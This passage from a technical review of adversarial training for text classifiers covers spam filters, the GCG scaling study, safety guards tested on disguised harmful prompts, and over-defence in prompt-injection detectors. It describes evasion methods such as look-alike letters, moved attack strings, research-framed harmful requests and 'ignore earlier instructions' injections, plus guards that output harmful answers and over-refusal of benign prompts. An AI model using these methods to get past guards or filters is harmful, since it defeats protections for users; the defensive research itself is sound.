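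Both studies tested chat models, not guard classifiers. A guard's developer could try the same approach with the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The developer would probably have to alter some harmless prompts too, for the same reason that DARWIN-Guard's training disguises harmless prompts.

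## Testing against attacks left out of training

A deployed classifier will receive attacks that its developers never thought of. Developers can estimate how well it will handle them by leaving some known attacks out of training and testing on those.

### How a held-out test works

The test has four steps:

1. Sort the available attacks into families by mechanism, such as misspellings, synonym swaps and role-play framing.
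2. Train a classifier on samples from some of the families.
3. Attack it with the other families, using messages that weren't in the training data either.
4. Run the same attacks on two more classifiers, one with no adversarial training and one trained on every family.

The last step is easy to skip, but the result means little without it. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy under a held-out attack with no adversarial training, $A_{\text{part}}$ the accuracy after training on the other families, and $A_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy after training on all of them. The gap $A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{part}}$ shows how much the classifier loses by not having trained on the attack. The share of the possible gain that carried over is

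$$R = \frac{A_{\text{part}} - A_0}{A_{\text{all}} - A_0}$$

Suppose the bank assistant trains on misspellings and then gets 70% of messages with swapped synonyms right, while a version trained on both attacks gets 90%. The gap is 20 points. If the assistant got 50% right before any adversarial training, half of the possible gain carried over. If it already got 70% right, none did. (These figures are invented.)

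Many studies test only on new samples of the attack used in training, so they don't measure whether the model can resist other attacks. A bank assistant trained on 1,000 misspelled messages might have learned to read through typos in general, or it might instead have memorised the tokens that make up common misspellings of "card" and "transfer". In either case it would do well on another 1,000 misspellings from the same program, so a different attack is needed to find out which it learned.

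Tests with the attack used in training and tests with other attacks can give very different results. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT on their A2T attack, A2T's success rate on short film reviews fell by more than a third, but TextFooler's fell by only one percentage point.

The result also depends on how the developer groups attacks into families. If swapping two letters and deleting one count as separate families, almost any classifier will appear to generalise. Holding out each family in turn gives a fairer picture, but it requires training one classifier per family. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out attacks to make any other decision. A developer who tries ten training settings and keeps the one that does best on the held-out attacks has, in effect, trained on them.

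### Spam messages and look-alike letters

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, published in September 2026, applies this test to a spam filter, which is an intent classifier with two labels. The researchers trained a small version of BERT, with 29 million parameters, on about 57,000 text messages. They then used static augmentation to make two hardened versions. For each, they added altered copies of a tenth of the spam to the training data and retrained. They trained one version on all nine of the study's attacks and the other on only two: inserting a letter into a word and inserting invisible characters.

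The visible attacks could change only the 500 most common spam keywords, not links or phone numbers. The table shows the share of altered spam that each version still caught.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (in both training sets) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (in both training sets) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
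| Extra spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Symbols for letters, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The researchers consider five of the held-out attacks, from extra spaces to replaced words, similar to inserting a letter. Training on two attacks came within 2.3 points of training on all nine for these five. It fell 19.8 points short on look-alike letters, even though accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a class of attacks but much less well to attacks that work differently. They think look-alike letters were the hardest case because no other held-out attack takes characters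 from another alphabet.

The look-alike gap is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for near-perfect transfer within a class is weaker than it looks. BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam altered by the five similar attacks, so there was little left to gain. As a share of the possible gain, the improvement was smaller for extra spaces (50%) than for look-alike letters (66%). The differences are also small for a test of 300 messages and a single training run. The version trained on fewer attacks did 4.1 points better on invisible characters, which both hardened versions had trained on. If chance can produce that difference, it can also produce a gap of 2.3 points.

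The researchers also tested the retrained classifiers on altered messages they had made earlier. Yoo and Qi found with film reviews that a retrained classifier can do very well on old samples and still fail often when the attack runs again.

Another problem is that the researchers altered only spam, in both training and testing, so BERT could have learned to treat strange characters as a sign of spam, which would have raised every figure in the table. The version trained on all nine attacks wrongly flagged only 0.82% of ordinary harmless messages, but this doesn't rule that out, because few of those messages would contain such characters.

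The researchers also didn't train a version on each of the two attacks separately, so it's unclear whether the improvement on look-alike letters came from the inserted letters, the invisible characters or the combination.

### Phone apps and voting classifiers

The same study tested three spam-filtering phone apps. The researchers sent the messages from a new SIM card, so the apps had no record of the sender and had to judge each message by its text.

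| App | Unaltered spam caught | With extra spaces | With invisible characters | With look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

An extra space in a keyword got about half of the spam past each app. The researchers also tested three online services for detecting spam in general text. On unaltered messages, SpamHunter caught 15% of the spam and OOPSpam caught 31%. Plino caught 83% but also flagged 65% of the harmless messages.

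The ordinary BERT classifier did much better than the apps on everything except look-alike letters, where it did no better. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on messages from the same collection as the test. But it also caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024, so the shared collection doesn't explain all of the advantage.

The researchers then looked for a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance. They combined classifiers that split text in different ways, hoping that an edit that fooled one would not fool the others. Their best combination used the BERT trained on two attacks and two older kinds of network, fastText and an LSTM, and flagged a message if any of the three did.

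Combining the three classifiers raised the share of look-alike spam caught from 79.7% for BERT alone to 88.6%. The LSTM helped because it caught 72.4% of these messages by itself, without adversarial training. All three classifiers missed many of the same messages, since the combination would have caught about 96% if their mistakes had been independent.

The voting rule mattered more than the choice of classifiers. The combination caught 48.6% of the look-alike spam when two of the three classifiers had to agree, and 20.6% when all three had to agree. A majority vote did worse than BERT alone because the two weaker classifiers could outvote it.

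Flagging a message when any one classifier votes to do so also combines the classifiers' false alarms. The combination wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless messages, compared with 0.3% for the original BERT. BERT trained on all nine attacks caught more look-alike spam than the combination (99.5%) and flagged fewer harmless messages (0.8%). Voting is therefore a poor substitute for training on an attack the developer knows about, but it may still be useful against an unknown one if the service can tolerate the extra false alarms.

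### Models and tasks in the scaling study

The spam study used one small model and quite mild edits. Howe and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested much stronger attacks on ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Each classifier assigned one of two labels. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy across training runs for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

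| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is favourable | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords match | 99.5% | 99.5% |
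| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On IMDB, the gradient-based GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no clear difference.

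Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, attacking the latest version each time. In the later rounds, up to 80% of the 1,000 training examples were adversarial, and the selection favored recent examples and those with a high loss. They strengthened the attack during training, from 8 GCG steps per example to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding. The largest models trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, which kept the total computation roughly similar.

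On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required much more.

### Transfer to a different attack or position

All of these results come from new samples of the training attack. Howe and colleagues also changed the attack after training, in five ways.

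| Training attack | Test attack | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carried over | Robustness carried over |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Robustness carried over | Robustness carried over |
| Random tokens | GCG | Some benefit | Little benefit |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Slow improvement, or none after a point | Most robustness carried over |
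| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start of the text | No reliable benefit | No reliable benefit |

Training on GCG, a strong attack, also helped against BEAST, a weaker one. Models of every size kept getting better at resisting BEAST for as long as training continued. BEAST uses a different search and produces more natural text, so the classifiers must have learned more than to recognize GCG's gibberish. But the two attacks belong to the same family, since both add a string of tokens at the end of the text.

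Training on a weak attack was much less useful against a strong one. Training on random tokens cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from just learning to expect odd text at the end of the input because they start out so fragile. Large models may already be able to do this and need training on more sophisticated attacks to improve further.

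The position tests are the most worrying part of the study for a developer. The string, search method and task were the same as in training, and only the string's position changed. When the string was moved from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models on the Spam task kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the string was moved to the start.

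One explanation is that the classifiers had learned to give little weight to the end of the input, which doesn't help when the string comes first. Another possible factor is that the models process tokens from left to right, so a string at the start can affect how they represent every later word, while a string at the end doesn't change how they represent the words before it. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. Howe and colleagues ran the test with the string at the start only once per model because it takes much more computation.

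The advantage of size also depended on the task. Even the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was robust to the moved string on Spam, but not on Harmless, where ordinary accuracy was much lower. A developer might see good transfer on an easy task and wrongly expect it on a hard one.

A developer can easily fix this failure by placing strings at random positions during training. More generally, a classifier can respond quite differently to two attacks that a person would call the same. When sorting attacks into families, a developer should therefore vary position and test its effect.

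### Computation for attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For each model they estimated how much computation GCG needs to reach a 2% success rate, and how this changes with the amount of adversarial training. On a chart where each step along an axis multiplies the amount by the same factor, the results fall roughly on straight lines. That corresponds to

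$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{training}}^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s$ were 1, doubling the computation for training would double what the attacker needs. On the Spam task, $s$ was below 1 for every size of model. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, and the developer would have to quadruple the training to double it.

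The attacker's advantage grew when the attack was one that the classifier hadn't trained on, or when the string appeared in a new place.

For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. This extrapolation assumes that the attacker keeps using the same methods.

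The two figures also aren't directly comparable. The developer trains the model once, and that training protects every message, while the attacker's figure covers an attack on a single message. Someone who wants to send a million spam emails would have to repeat the attack a million times, unless one string works on many of them. For someone who needs to get only one harmful request past a guard, even a large increase in the attacker's figure may not be much of an obstacle.

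### Guard classifiers on newly written prompts

The researchers in the spam and scaling studies trained their own classifiers, so they knew which attacks the classifiers had not seen. Outsiders usually don't know what a published guard's training data contained. One way to test such a guard is to write new prompts and compare its results on them with its results on well-known test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this with ten guards from companies and research groups.

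The test used 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. Many of the new ones gave a harmful request a respectable purpose, such as academic research or a company's security check. The paper's overview gives detection rates of 54% to 91% on the public prompts and 3% to 50% on the new ones. Its detailed results, which cover nine of the guards, instead give 51% to 91% and 24% to 51%. The 3% probably refers to one type of prompt, since the guards together got only about 3% of the business-themed ones right.

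Even the detailed figures are hard to compare, because they combine accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A guard that flags almost nothing would classify most harmless prompts correctly, so it would score much higher on the public set even if it were no better at catching attacks there.

The last two columns below correct for this. They are estimates that assume each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

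| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The accuracy gap shrinks from 26 points to about 3 for LlamaGuard-3-8B but hardly changes for the three best guards. Qwen3Guard, the model that DARWIN-Guard's developers started from, caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about three in ten of the new ones.

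Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts, or on ones very like them, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. There are at least two other explanations:

- **The new prompts may simply be harder.** Most of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful or use well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones sound like ordinary office requests. A guard that had seen neither set in training could show the same gap. New prompts written in the style of the public ones would help to settle this. If a guard caught those, the difficulty would lie in the disguise and not in the novelty.
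- **Some of the labels are debatable.** The new prompts include a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. The study appears to count a guard as wrong for letting such messages through, but many companies would want it to. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows that they applied the same standard, not that every guard should share it.

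The gap for the best guards is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is far larger than the margin of error for the new prompts, which is about 8 points.

Young recommends judging guards by how well they generalise and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But that guard had little accuracy to lose, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new attacks and many more of the known ones, and it flagged only 12% of harmless prompts. A small drop in accuracy is a good reason to choose a guard only if its accuracy on new attacks is also high.

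In the evaluation, two of the guards also answered the prompt instead of labelling it, in 11% and 14% of their responses, and some of the answers contained the harmful material requested. This can happen because many guards are chat models that have learned to write "safe" or "unsafe" but can still write something else. A classification head with one output per label can only choose among its labels, so a held-out test on one would never reveal this failure.

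### Classifiers with and without trained heads

A classifier's design can also affect how well it handles unfamiliar attacks, before any adversarial training. Chen and colleagues examined this in August 2026 with maths problems disguised as programming tasks. They tested trained heads and two methods that need labelled examples but no training.

Both methods run the examples through a language model and record its activations. For a message of $T$ tokens, let $y_t$ be the list of $d$ numbers that some part of the model produces for token $t$. The first method, VecStat, averages these lists:

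$$S_{\text{vec}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t$$

It does this for the labelled examples of each intent, and then gives a new message the intent whose average is most similar to its own. The second method, NormStat, keeps only the average size of the lists,

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert y_t \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

together with how much that size varies. If one token's activations are (3, 4) and another's are (4, 3), NormStat treats them as identical, while VecStat can tell them apart.

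Chen and colleagues set up each classifier to separate maths, code and general text, using only ordinary examples and no disguised problems. The table shows how often each classifier still labelled disguised problems as maths. The trained heads used either the average of the last layer's activations or the last token's activations, and the VecStat figures are for the version that compares directions.

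| Language model | Classifier | Original problems | Programming words added | Structure changed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Trained head, average | 86.9% | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| | Trained head, last token | 96.8% | 61.6% | 0.9% |
| | VecStat | 96.8% | 64.9% | 30.3% |
| | NormStat | 97.9% | 92.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained head, average | 77.3% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| | Trained head, last token | 81.2% | 36.7% | 1.5% |
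| | VecStat | 94.2% | 78.6% | 54.8% |
| | NormStat | 92.9% | 36.1% | 27.0% |

The methods without training were more robust when the structure changed. Chen and colleagues think a trained head learns a boundary that depends heavily on vocabulary, so programming words push a maths problem across it. Every classifier in the table scored close to zero on the problems disguised as bug reports.

A bias against answering "code" may explain some of NormStat's impressive results on Qwen3-32B. NormStat recognised only 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks, as code, and only 10% with Qwen3-8B. A classifier that rarely answers "code" will do well on a test in which the right answer is always "maths". VecStat recognised at least 95% of the same coding tasks, so its advantage over the trained heads is more convincing.

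The comparison still doesn't show that training itself caused the trained heads' worse results. Those heads used activations from only the last part of the model, while VecStat and NormStat used activations from all of it. A head trained on activations from every layer might have done better. The trained heads' results also varied a lot between runs. For the last-token head on Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation on the mildest disguise was 32 points, nearly as large as its average accuracy.

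VecStat would be a risky choice for a bank assistant with 77 similar intents. In sorting maths problems into seven subfields, it averaged about 55% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 79% for a trained head, and it recognised only 2% of the problems in one subfield. Developers of guards have more reason to try it, perhaps as a second check alongside a trained classifier, because a guard may need to separate only a few broad categories.

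### Comparing the results

All four studies found that a high score on familiar inputs is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. In the two that used adversarial training, some robustness carried over to new attacks, and more did when the new attack resembled the old. Training can still help against unknown attacks. DARWIN-Guard was trained on a wide range of disguises, and attacks from families left out of its training succeeded about half as often against the final version as against an early one. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* and *PIPETTE* give similar evidence for chat models and agents. The failures in the spam and scaling studies came after training on only one or two attacks, so they may reflect narrow training more than adversarial training in general.

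The studies' designs make it hard to go further and say how much robustness a developer should expect to carry over.

| Study | Adversarial training | Comparison with training on the held-out attack | New attack on each classifier | Harmless messages or other labels also attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* | Yes, added once | Yes | No, the same altered messages each time | No, only spam |
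| Howe and colleagues | Yes, in rounds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Young | Unknown | No | No, fixed prompts | Ten harmless prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | None | No | No, fixed rewrites | No, only maths |

The 19.8-point gap in the spam study can't be compared directly with the failure against strings at the start of the text. The spam researchers know how well their classifier could have done with full training, but they didn't attack the retrained version again. Howe and colleagues attacked each version again but didn't train one on strings at the start, so nobody knows how much of the failure such training would fix. Young's gap can't be compared with either result because the guards' training data is unknown.

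None of the four papers tested adversarial training on a classifier with many similar intents. A bank can run that experiment itself by leaving one attack family out of training at a time and generating new attacks against each resulting classifier. With 77 intents, it should also record which wrong intent each attack produces, because mistaking a lost card for a late one is more serious than confusing two kinds of top-up.

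## Measuring false alarms and lost accuracy

Adversarial training can make a classifier worse on ordinary messages by lowering its clean accuracy or raising its false-positive rate. Clean accuracy is the natural measure for a bank assistant, which assigns an intent to every message. The false-positive rate usually matters more for a guard classifier or a spam filter. Most of the messages these classifiers receive are harmless, so a rise too small to notice in the accuracy figure can produce many false alarms.

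### Precision when malicious messages are rare

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are malicious. Suppose a service receives $N$ messages, of which a share $\pi$ is malicious. The classifier flags a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of the $N\pi$ malicious messages and a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the $N(1-\pi)$ harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels $N$ and gives

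$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a BERT spam filter caught 98.94% of unaltered spam and flagged 0.30% of harmless messages before adversarial training. After training on all nine attacks, it caught 98.66% and flagged 0.82%. Its accuracy on the unaltered test set, which was half spam, fell only from 99.33% to 98.93%. The table shows the formula's results when spam is rarer.

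| Share of spam | Precision before training | Precision after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 76.9% | 54.9% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are spam, the original classifier catches 989 of them and wrongly flags 297 harmless messages. The retrained one catches almost as many, 987, but wrongly flags 812 harmless messages, over 500 more than the original.

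Estimates of the real share of spam among text messages range from 13.4%, in a 2012 collection, to as high as 35%, in a recent estimate. A guard on a general-purpose chat assistant probably receives a much smaller share of malicious messages, so the bottom rows are more relevant to guards.

The same arithmetic applies when a bank assistant acts automatically on one rare intent. If 1% of messages report theft and the assistant freezes a card whenever it detects such a report, nearly half of the freezes would be mistakes at the retrained classifier's error rates.

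The comparison uses only one training run of each version. Among 5,000 harmless messages, there were 15 false alarms before adversarial training and 41 after it. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two other classifiers five times each, and the standard deviation of the false-positive rate was between a tenth and a fifth of its average. If BERT's rate varies by a similar proportion, chance alone is unlikely to explain the near tripling, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

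The table's figures also hold only if the spammers don't alter their messages. If all of them used look-alike letters, the original classifier would catch only 41.3% of the spam, while the retrained one would catch 99.5%. If 5% of messages were spam, their precision would then be almost the same, at about 88% and 87%. The extra false alarms are therefore easier to justify where attacks are common.

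### Over-defence

A classifier can raise false alarms because it has learned to treat certain words or formats as signs of malice. Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*. They studied guards that detect prompt injections, many of which tell an AI system to ignore its earlier instructions. A guard trained on such attacks may flag a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

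Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless messages containing words typical of attacks, to measure false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless messages, then selected words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results.

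| Guard | Ordinary harmless messages passed | Harmless messages with trigger words passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.2% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.9% | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.2% | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 90.8% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 85.7% | 87.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 messages with trigger words, but it also flagged most ordinary messages, so trigger words account for only some of its false alarms. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case of over-defence, because it passed 86% of ordinary messages but only 57% of those with trigger words. Llama Guard 3 passed nearly everything, including most of the attacks.

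Li and Liu's development of their own guard, InjecGuard, shows how extra attack data can cause over-defence. They added 435 prompt injections in unusual formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, to a training set of roughly 76,000 messages. The share of attacks the guard caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, and it passed slightly more of the ordinary harmless messages. But the share of trigger-word messages it passed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%, a drop that a developer would have missed by checking only the first two measures.

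To fix this, Li and Liu fed the trained guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. Retraining from scratch took more computation than continuing to train the existing guard, but it raised the pass rate on trigger-word messages to 87.3% rather than 68.1%.

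*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the same work published under a new name, with its reported lead over the best existing model lowered from 30.8% to 30.4%. The test may still overstate the guard's performance, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the harmless training sentences and the test messages from the same kind of prompt.

Shire and Kim found that this kind of fix may not carry over to messages from other sources. They trained three prompt-injection detectors and tested them on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system instructions. Of these, 872 came from public collections of chats and instructions, and 600 were written for the test. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision with the share of attacks caught.

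| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Public security-related prompts flagged | Purpose-written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa-v3 looks nearly perfect on the ordinary test, yet it flagged almost a third of the public prompts. Mislabelled prompts don't explain this, since two people independently judged whether each of 200 sampled prompts was harmless and disagreed on only one. When Shire and Kim added purpose-written harmless prompts to the training data, false alarms on similar test prompts almost disappeared, but the false-positive rate on the public prompts stayed far above 10%, even when they added more. They didn't try adding harmless prompts from the public collections, which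 seems the obvious next step.

Formatting can also trigger false alarms. Shire and Kim took 333 of their harmless prompts and wrapped each in a data format, surrounded it with other text, or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 81% of these altered prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem, mainly in chat models trained to resist prompt injections. Adding one trigger token raised false refusals by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task to the end of a prompt raised rejections from below 10% to as much as 90%.

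General guards now raise far fewer false alarms on trigger words than the detectors Li and Liu tested in 2024. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the NotInject messages with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6% of the same groups, and LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard, flagged none. Each group has only 113 messages, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four messages.

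A low score on one test of over-blocking doesn't guarantee a low score on another. In *DARWIN*, for example, the trained guard's false-positive rate was about eight times as high on JBB-Benign as on XSTest. These tests deliberately collect difficult messages, so their rates shouldn't go straight into the precision formula. If a share $q$ of a service's harmless messages resembles the difficult ones, its overall false-positive rate is roughly

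$$\text{FPR} = (1-q)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,\text{FPR}_{\text{difficult}}$$

DeBERTa-v3 falsely flags 1.2% of ordinary prompts and 31.4% of public prompts related to security. Its overall false alarm rate would therefore be 1.5% if 1% of harmless messages concern security, and 4.3% if 10% do. The same detector might suit a shop's assistant but be unusable on a programming forum.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

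Researchers disagree about whether a more robust classifier has to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it does for one simple kind of artificial data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of clue:

- One strong clue, which equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%.
- $d$ weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

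A single weak clue barely helps predict the label, but the average of $d$ weak clues has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak clues and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues. But an attacker who can shift every clue by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can make all the weak clues look as though they came from the opposite label, while barely affecting the strong clue.

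Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy under this attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most 19% right under attack. In 100 typical examples, the strong clue is wrong in five, and a classifier that makes only one error must follow the weak clues in at least four of those five. The attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95 examples, where the strong clue is right. The inputs in the two situations are indistinguishable, so the classifier again follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right with or without the attack, but its ordinary accuracy is four points lower than the first classifier's.

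More data can't remove this trade-off, because no classifier for these examples is both robust and 99% accurate. Text may not work the same way. If an edit preserves a message's intent, a careful reader should be able to label both versions correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier may well exist. Tsipras and colleagues respond that a trained model can still depend on fragile clues and lose accuracy when it can no longer use them. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) likewise attributes the trade-off to shortcuts that work only in the setting where the model was trained. On this view, some of the lost accuracy would have disappeared anyway once customers began to write differently.

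Results for text are mixed. Zhu and colleagues note that early studies of language models mostly found that adversarial training improved both accuracy and robustness, but in their own tests the outcome depended on the method. The table compares ordinary BERT with PGD, which shifts the embeddings in several steps, and TA-VAT, which also accounts for each token's importance. QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question, and AG News sorts news by topic.

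| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | PGD | TA-VAT | Accuracy under TextFooler, ordinary | PGD | TA-VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3% | 89.1% | 91.4% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| QNLI | 90.6% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| IMDB | 91.2% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 24.5% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| AG News | 91.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 20.5% | 37.2% | 39.7% |

PGD lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets. TA-VAT raised it slightly on three, and was about as robust as PGD or better on every dataset except SST-2. Part of PGD's accuracy loss therefore seems to come from the method and not from robustness itself. Some of the differences are tiny, though, such as TA-VAT's loss on SST-2, which is about eight of 872 sentences.

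These results are consistent with the proof, because even the best of these classifiers got most messages wrong under attack, and a trade-off could still appear at higher levels of robustness. The proof concerns the best possible classifier, while a real one can often improve in both clean accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on images when training data was scarce and lowered it when data was plentiful. It is reasonable to expect an intent classifier to lose a little clean accuracy, but a large loss is a reason to check the adversarial samples for wrong labels or try another method.

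### Choosing a threshold

A guard that outputs a probability of harm needs a threshold above which it flags a message. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Any guard can therefore appear more robust by flagging more messages, so comparing guards by detection rate is misleading when their false-positive rates differ.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports extreme results for two prompt-injection detectors. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless messages. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless messages but caught just 8% of indirect injections, which attackers hide in material the AI system reads. Changing the prompt of a language model used as a judge raised its detection of indirect injections from 11% to 93% and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the paper's own classifier caught 68.2%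 of indirect injections, compared with 46.0% for a language model with the best usable prompt.

A developer can make the same kind of comparison before and after adversarial training:

1. Decide how many false alarms the service can tolerate, before looking at any robustness results.
2. Score a large set of harmless messages from real traffic with each classifier, and set its threshold so that it stays within this budget. With 10,000 messages and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold should let the classifier flag the ten highest-scoring messages and no more.
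3. Check the false-positive rate on separate harmless messages, including some with trigger words and unusual formats.
4. Attack each classifier at its own threshold and compare how many attacks it catches.

The budget can come from the precision the service needs. If $P$ is the lowest acceptable precision, rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}$$

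To reach 90% precision when 1% of messages are spam, the retrained BERT would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly an eighth of what it was. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of harmless messages. Even a test of 3,000 with no false alarms shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

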